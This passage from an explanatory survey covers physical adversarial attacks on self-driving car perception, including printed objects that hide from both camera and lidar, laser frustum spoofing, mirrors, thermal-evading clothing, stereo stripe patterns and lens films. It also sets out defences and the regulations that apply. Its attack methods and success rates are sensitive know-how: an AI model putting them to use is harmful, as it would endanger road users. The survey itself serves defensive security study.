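Combining sensors protects a car only if the attacker can't mislead all of them at once. Cao and colleagues attacked the camera and lidar simultaneously, using 3D-printed objects whose shape affects both the camera image and the lidar points. Their program started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved points on its surface by up to about 2 centimetres in each direction. It simulated what both sensors would record and adjusted the shape until the detection models for both sensors missed the object.

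The main test used 100 recorded road scenes for each object and combination of models. An attack succeeded only if the camera model and the lidar model both missed the object, so no rule for combining their outputs could have recovered it. Both models missed the cones and benches in every scene, and the child-sized toy cars in 91 to 97%. Random bumps of a similar size hid the cone in only 8%, so the effect came from the design. When the changes to the cone were much smaller, at most half a centimetre in each direction, both models still missed it in 76% of scenes.

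The researchers then ran three more realistic tests:

| Test | Ordinary object | Adversarial object |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size cube, lidar on a real vehicle | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Miniature cone, real camera and lidar | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Detected at 2 of 20 positions |
| Full driving system in simulation, 30 km/h | Car stopped in all 100 runs | Car hit the cone in all 100 runs |

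In simulation, the attack targeted Baidu's Apollo, an open-source driving system that the researchers could inspect. They never tested a full-size object against both sensors at once. The miniature test corresponded to a cone 3 to 3.5 metres ahead, but the researchers gave the braking distance as 7 metres at 25 miles an hour. The simulation covered the whole approach but used simulated sensors. The attack hides only the printed object, not a pedestrian standing nearby.

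Filters and retraining helped only partly. The best filter reduced the attack's success rate for the cone from 100% to 66% without making the system miss ordinary cones. Retraining one camera model on adversarial objects reduced the rate for the bench to 69%. Cao and colleagues did not test attacks designed to beat these defences.

They also suggested adding radar, but warned that an object's shape can affect radar too. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (2024) later used a single type of object to attack lidar, camera and radar together. In a test with a real vehicle, two small objects were enough to keep another vehicle hidden from the perception system. This is more serious than hiding a cone, because the attack made an existing obstacle disappear.

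An attacker can also use lasers to add false points to the lidar's data. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that simple versions of this attack failed against camera-lidar fusion. They then designed a "frustum attack", named after the pyramid-shaped region of space that corresponds to a box in a camera image. It places false points in the same direction as a real object but at a different distance. A cross-check works only for quantities that both sensors measure well, and a single camera estimates distance poorly. The camera still detects an object in that direction, so its data appear to match the lidar's.

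Flat mirrors can mislead lidar without any electronics, according to an abstract by Yahia, Alla and colleagues in USENIX's *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions* (2026), the programme of a vehicle-security conference. In their tests on a full driving system, reflections created phantom obstacles that triggered emergency braking, and deflecting the laser beams hid real obstacles. A mirror of 0.18 square metres, about the size of three sheets of office paper, was enough to create a phantom.

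### Clothing that also disguises body heat

Colours printed on cloth do not show up in a thermal image, so clothing designed to fool an ordinary camera should not fool a thermal one. An attacker has to change how much heat reaches the camera from different parts of the body. Gupta and Passerone describe a pattern resembling a QR code, presented as clothing in 2022, that hid people from infrared detectors at a range of viewing angles. The 2025 work on event cameras also showed that using a different kind of camera does not by itself prevent attacks with clothing.

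A car with both an ordinary and a thermal camera is harder to fool. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt and trousers that target both cameras. Some areas carry printed colours and others a thin metal film that looks cold to a thermal camera, so the film does not cover the printed pattern.

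Five volunteers took part in indoor and outdoor tests at distances of 2 to 15 metres, farther than in most earlier clothing experiments. The researchers recorded 116 videos and ran 5,220 pairs of images through several detectors. These are the shares of people the detectors missed:

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Adversarial clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Merges the images early | 15.2% | 73.5% |
| Merges features midway | 19.6% | 76.5% |
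| Merges the detections at the end | 15.3% | 79.2% |
| Ordinary camera only | 9.4% | 61.2% |
| Thermal camera only | 11.6% | 64.4% |

The adversarial clothes averaged 71.0%, down from 99.6% in digital tests. Some of the apparent misses may be people the detector found but boxed inaccurately, because Zhu and colleagues counted a detection only if its box overlapped the correct one by at least 0.5.

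The separate detectors may offer a better defence than the table suggests. If a car brakes when either detects a person, the attack has to fool both at the same moment. With independent misses, that would happen in

0.612 × 0.644 ≈ 39%

of images. It could not happen in more than 61.2%, the success rate against the ordinary camera alone. Both figures are below the rates for the three merged designs, so merging the images inside one network may give up some of the protection that a second camera offers.

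An attacker might not need to know how the car merges its images. A pattern designed against several types of detector at once succeeded in 76 to 99% of digital tests on four detectors it had not targeted. It still succeeded at least 70% of the time against eight defences, including adversarial training and methods that remove patches. None of these tests involved a car's braking system.

### Stripes that distort stereo depth

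A stereo camera finds the same point in its left and right images and measures the sideways shift between them, called the disparity. Nearby points shift more than distant ones:

distance = *f* × *B* ÷ *d*,

where *f* is the focal length in pixels, *B* the space between the cameras and *d* the disparity. If *f* is 1,000 pixels and *B* is 0.2 metres, a disparity of 10 pixels means that the object is 20 metres away.

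The software tries many disparities and picks the one with the lowest matching cost, *C*(*d*), a measure of how poorly the two images match at that shift. *DepthVanish* (2025) explains why repeated patterns cause trouble. If the pattern repeats every *s* pixels, then

*C*(*d*) ≈ *C*(*d* + *ns*)

for any whole number *n*. With stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, disparities of 5, 10 and 15 pixels would all fit. The software could place the object at 40, 20 or 13 metres. An error in one direction might make the car brake for no reason, and an error in the other might make it brake too late.

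Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi at the University of Florida found this weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. In one test, described in the university's announcement *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle closer than it was, by enough to trigger a response such as braking. The announcement gives no success rates or distance errors.

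A simple repeated pattern does not always fool the depth software. In *DepthVanish*, a system shown a small patch with such a pattern estimated the patch's distance as 7.1 metres, when the true distance was 7. The Florida team, however, reported that a small pattern could be enough if it was in the right place. Differences in the patterns or the software may explain the disagreement.

*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a camouflage that covers a vehicle's whole surface, rather than a flat pattern, and is designed to make the vehicle blend into the background in the depth estimate. The camouflage caused a full driving pipeline to miss obstacles and plan faulty paths. Missing an obstacle is probably more dangerous than judging it to be too close, because the car may not brake at all.

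For conventional algorithms, the Florida team's defence recognises a repeated pattern and stops the software from choosing the wrong match. The team also modified AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested the defences in simulation and on a real vehicle. The defences should help even without an attacker, since an ordinary fence can cause the same error.

### Changing what the sensor receives

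Extra sensors and better depth software still depend on undistorted light. Calipari, Kühr and colleagues, in work listed in the USENIX programme, put a transparent film over a lidar or camera to bend the incoming light by a fixed angle. They tested the attack on an autonomous research vehicle. A 20-degree shift disrupted lane detection and the lidar's tracking of the vehicle's movement, but hardly changed the object detector's confidence.

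High confidence is no reassurance here, because the detector still recognises the objects but in the wrong places. A 20-degree shift moves an object 10 metres ahead sideways by

10 × tan 20° ≈ 3.6 metres,

the full width of a US highway lane. The car's own motion could expose such a shift. When a car drives straight ahead, the scene appears to expand from a point directly in front of it. If that point suddenly moves to one side while the wheels stay straight, the sensor's view has probably changed. The researchers themselves propose looking for physical traces of the film and for scenes that don't make sense.

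Scratches on a camera lens can also create streaks of light and shift the estimated distance of objects, as *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) showed. Scratching one lens of a commercial stereo camera was enough for the attack to work, because the camera needs the images from both lenses to calculate depth.

Three defences failed to solve the problem. Software that removed lens flare reduced the error but risked removing real parts of the scene, and general image enhancement sometimes made the error worse. Adversarial training did not stop an attack redesigned for the retrained model. The study concludes that a car probably needs to inspect its lenses instead of relying on the depth output. Unlike a marking on the road, both attacks require access to the car, so a check before each trip might catch many cases.

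### Checking whether an object's movement is plausible

Software can also compare what a sensor reports now with what it reported a moment ago. Suppose a camera records 20 frames a second and the car ahead seems to jump half a metre sideways between two frames. That is a sideways speed of 10 metres per second. To reach it in one frame from straight-ahead driving, the car would need an acceleration of

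10 ÷ 0.05 = 200 metres per second squared,

about 20 times what ordinary tyres can deliver. A tracker that rejected such jumps would make it harder to shift a car's box and send its track the wrong way, as Jia and colleagues did.

An attacker could respond by moving the box gradually. If the box accelerated sideways at 3 metres per second squared, which is plausible for a swerving car, it could drift by 1.5 metres in the first second. Only another sensor could then show that the real car had stayed in its lane. A sudden disappearance is easier to question, because a car 15 metres ahead cannot vanish from an open road.

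*What Would Trojans Do?* proposes that the car keep separate tracks for each sensor and combine them only afterwards. A separate monitor calculates how likely the sensors are to disagree this much by chance. Such checks still seem rare. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, reports a lack of defences that check consistency between sensors.

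### Checking a lane against a map

A stored map can provide a check on lane lines that other sensors mostly cannot, because a sticker on the road does not change the map. It could record where each lane runs and which way its traffic travels. The car would compare the detected lane with the mapped one and would not follow the detected lane if the two differed too much.

Ordinary satellite positioning may be too inaccurate to tell one lane from the next, but the direction of travel may be easier to check. In the follow-up to the Keen test, the Tesla moved 5.1 metres sideways. If it did so over 30 metres of road, its path was on average about 10 degrees off the correct one. A car with data on the road's direction, accurate to within a few degrees, could have rejected that path without needing its exact position.

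The dirty road patch would be harder to detect this way. It needed to move a car only 0.735 metres sideways, over roughly 28 metres at 65 miles an hour. That is an average angle of about 1.5 degrees, which could look like an ordinary steering correction. To detect the drift in time, the car would have to measure its sideways position in the lane to well within 0.7 metres. Cars that match their lidar readings to a detailed map can often do this.

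The car can also use other traffic as a check. If radar or lidar detects vehicles approaching in the lane the camera has selected, the car should not enter it. This would work without a map, but not on an empty road.

A lane map, like a speed-limit map, may miss roadworks, so a car that always followed it might drive into a closed lane. A map the car builds from its own cameras is not an independent check on them, and researchers have already attacked such mapping from the roadside. No one appears to have published a test of how well map or traffic checks stop attacks that use road patches or stickers.

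### Steering when the camera is unsure

A car without a good map can still respond to evidence that its lane detection has become unreliable. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenPilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached a dirty road patch. OpenPilot already responded to such drops by relying less on the lane lines and more on a path that the network predicted directly, but the patch bent that path too.

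The researchers, who included members of the team that had designed the patch, changed what the software does when confidence falls below a threshold:

1. It runs the lane network 20 times, each time with a random 20% of the units in some layers switched off, and measures how much the lane points vary. It adds the network's own estimate of noise in the image. The total gives a margin of error around each line.
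2. It looks through the last seven frames, or 0.35 seconds, and uses the most confident lane output.
3. It plans a path that gives more weight to the more certain line.
4. It brakes, so that the car has more time before it reaches the part of the road it is unsure about.

If *U* is the total uncertainty along a line, the left line gets the weight

*U*(right) ÷ [*U*(left) + *U*(right)].

If the uncertainty were 0.6 for the left line and 0.2 for the right, the left line would get a quarter of the weight and the right line three quarters. The software then mixes this path with OpenPilot's original one, and gives the original less weight as confidence falls.

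In a driving simulator, patches pushed the car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways under the original system, enough to leave the lane. Under the modified system, the car moved only 0.1 to 0.4 metres and stayed in its lane, a reduction of 55 to 91% depending on the patch. On recorded highway images, where the researchers could not change the car's speed, the reduction was about 67%. The modified system also drove normally on those images when there was no patch.

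These gains are larger than those image filters achieved against the same kind of attack. However, the patches targeted the original OpenPilot. An attacker who knew about the defence could try to design a patch that bends the detected lane while keeping confidence high. Jiao and colleagues did not test such a patch. The memory of recent frames would also help only briefly, because after the first 0.35 seconds every stored frame would show the patch. In one test the patch was 96 metres long, so a car at 20 metres per second would be on it for nearly 5 seconds.

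### Drivers, emergency brakes and limits on commands

When perception and planning both fail, a car still has its emergency brakes, limits on its control commands and, at Level 2, a driver. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* compared these safeguards in six simulated traffic situations, and it inserted errors into the network's output instead of using printed patches.

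The errors made the vehicle ahead seem farther away, bent the car's path, or did both. These are the shares of accidents that each combination prevented, with a driver who took 2.5 seconds to react:

| Safeguards | Distance error | Path error | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 40% | 48% | 69% |
| Driver and command limits | 45% | 46% | 38% |
| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with the false data | 51% | 47% | 50% |
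| Driver, command limits and emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 53% | 52% |
| Emergency braking with its own sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |
| Backup neural network | 33% | 40% | 23% |

The command limits, copied from checks in OpenPilot's hardware interface, block acceleration above 2 metres per second squared and braking above 3.5. They prevented few accidents, probably because an attack doesn't need extreme commands. Gentle acceleration towards a slower car can cause a crash if it continues for long enough.

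A second controller is not necessarily a safe fallback. One backup network took over when its commands differed too much from OpenPilot's. Given correct sensor data, it prevented nearly all of the forward collisions that distance errors caused, but the car then left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in 66% of those runs.

More safeguards did not always help. With both errors present, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents. Adding the command limits reduced this to 38%, and adding emergency braking as well raised it to 50 or 52%. The study attributes the overall drop to emergency braking, which took priority over the driver's actions, but that can't be the whole explanation because the rate fell before emergency braking was added. The command limits may have interfered with the driver's response in some way that the study does not examine.

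Path errors were much harder to correct on very slippery roads. With the driver, the command limits and emergency braking all in place, and the braking relying on the false data, the prevention rate was 47% on a dry road. Halving the grip barely changed the rate, but it fell to 18% at a quarter of normal grip, which is roughly the grip on ice. Giving emergency braking an independent sensor would not solve this problem, because the car may have to steer back into its lane as well as stop.

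### What the rules require

Rules could oblige manufacturers to build in such safeguards, but none of the main documents sets a test in which a car has to cope with an adversarial sticker, sign or garment:

| Document | Does it bind carmakers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (2021) | Yes, in countries that apply it, including EU members, but not in the US | Manufacturers must assess and reduce cybersecurity risks before a type of car can be approved |
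| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | No, but manufacturers commonly use it to help meet Regulation 155 | A process for analysing threats to a vehicle's electronics |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | No | The safety of AI in road vehicles, mainly errors that arise without an attacker |
| NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance (2022) | No | Manufacturers should consider manipulated sensor inputs, including altered road signs |
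| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, but its requirements for high-risk AI do not apply directly to cars | High-risk AI systems need protection against adversarial examples |

UN Regulation 155 comes closest to a binding duty to defend against physical attacks on perception. Most of the threats in its annex involve hacking, such as attacks on servers, wireless links or software updates. The nearest entry concerns interference with sensors, and it is debatable whether tape on a road sign counts, since the attacker never touches the car's electronics. But manufacturers must also consider relevant risks outside the list, so an approval authority could reasonably ask about physical attacks.

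ISO/SAE 21434 describes how manufacturers should assess a threat but doesn't specify which defence to use. Manufacturers rate the possible harm and how feasible the attack is, then decide whether to reduce the risk or accept it. A manufacturer could follow the standard, judge an attack with road stickers unlikely and do nothing about it. Experience gives that judgement some support. In a USENIX keynote abstract, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity noted that confirmed vehicle security incidents are still largely limited to theft and chip tuning.

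A standard analysis may also overlook these attacks. At the same conference, Woo and Lee of the Korea Testing & Research Institute presented an extended version of the ISO/SAE 21434 process that adds catalogues of attacks on AI. They applied it to an automated driving system and found 29% more AI-specific risks than with a common method designed for software. The 38 checklists they produced covered all 32 threat categories in Regulation 155's annex. Checklists help analysts avoid missing risks, but they do not show that the car can withstand an attack.

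Manufacturers who follow the safety standard ISO/PAS 8800 have to show that weaknesses in an AI model's output do not create unacceptable risks on the road. A lane detector that treats false lines as real has such a weakness whether a vandal or a careless road crew made the lines, so the standard could support fixes that help against both.

Of the guidance for US manufacturers, NHTSA's is the most explicit about driving. It mentions altered signs, blinded cameras and inputs that cause false detections by machine-learning models. The advice is voluntary, but NHTSA can order a recall if a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety. The agency would have to show that a weakness to stickers or patterned clothing met that standard.

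The EU AI Act explicitly requires high-risk AI systems to have measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. But the Act, as adopted in 2024, leaves cars mainly to the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws for AI used as a safety component. Until such rules apply, the Act does not directly require carmakers to protect their driving systems against adversarial patterns.
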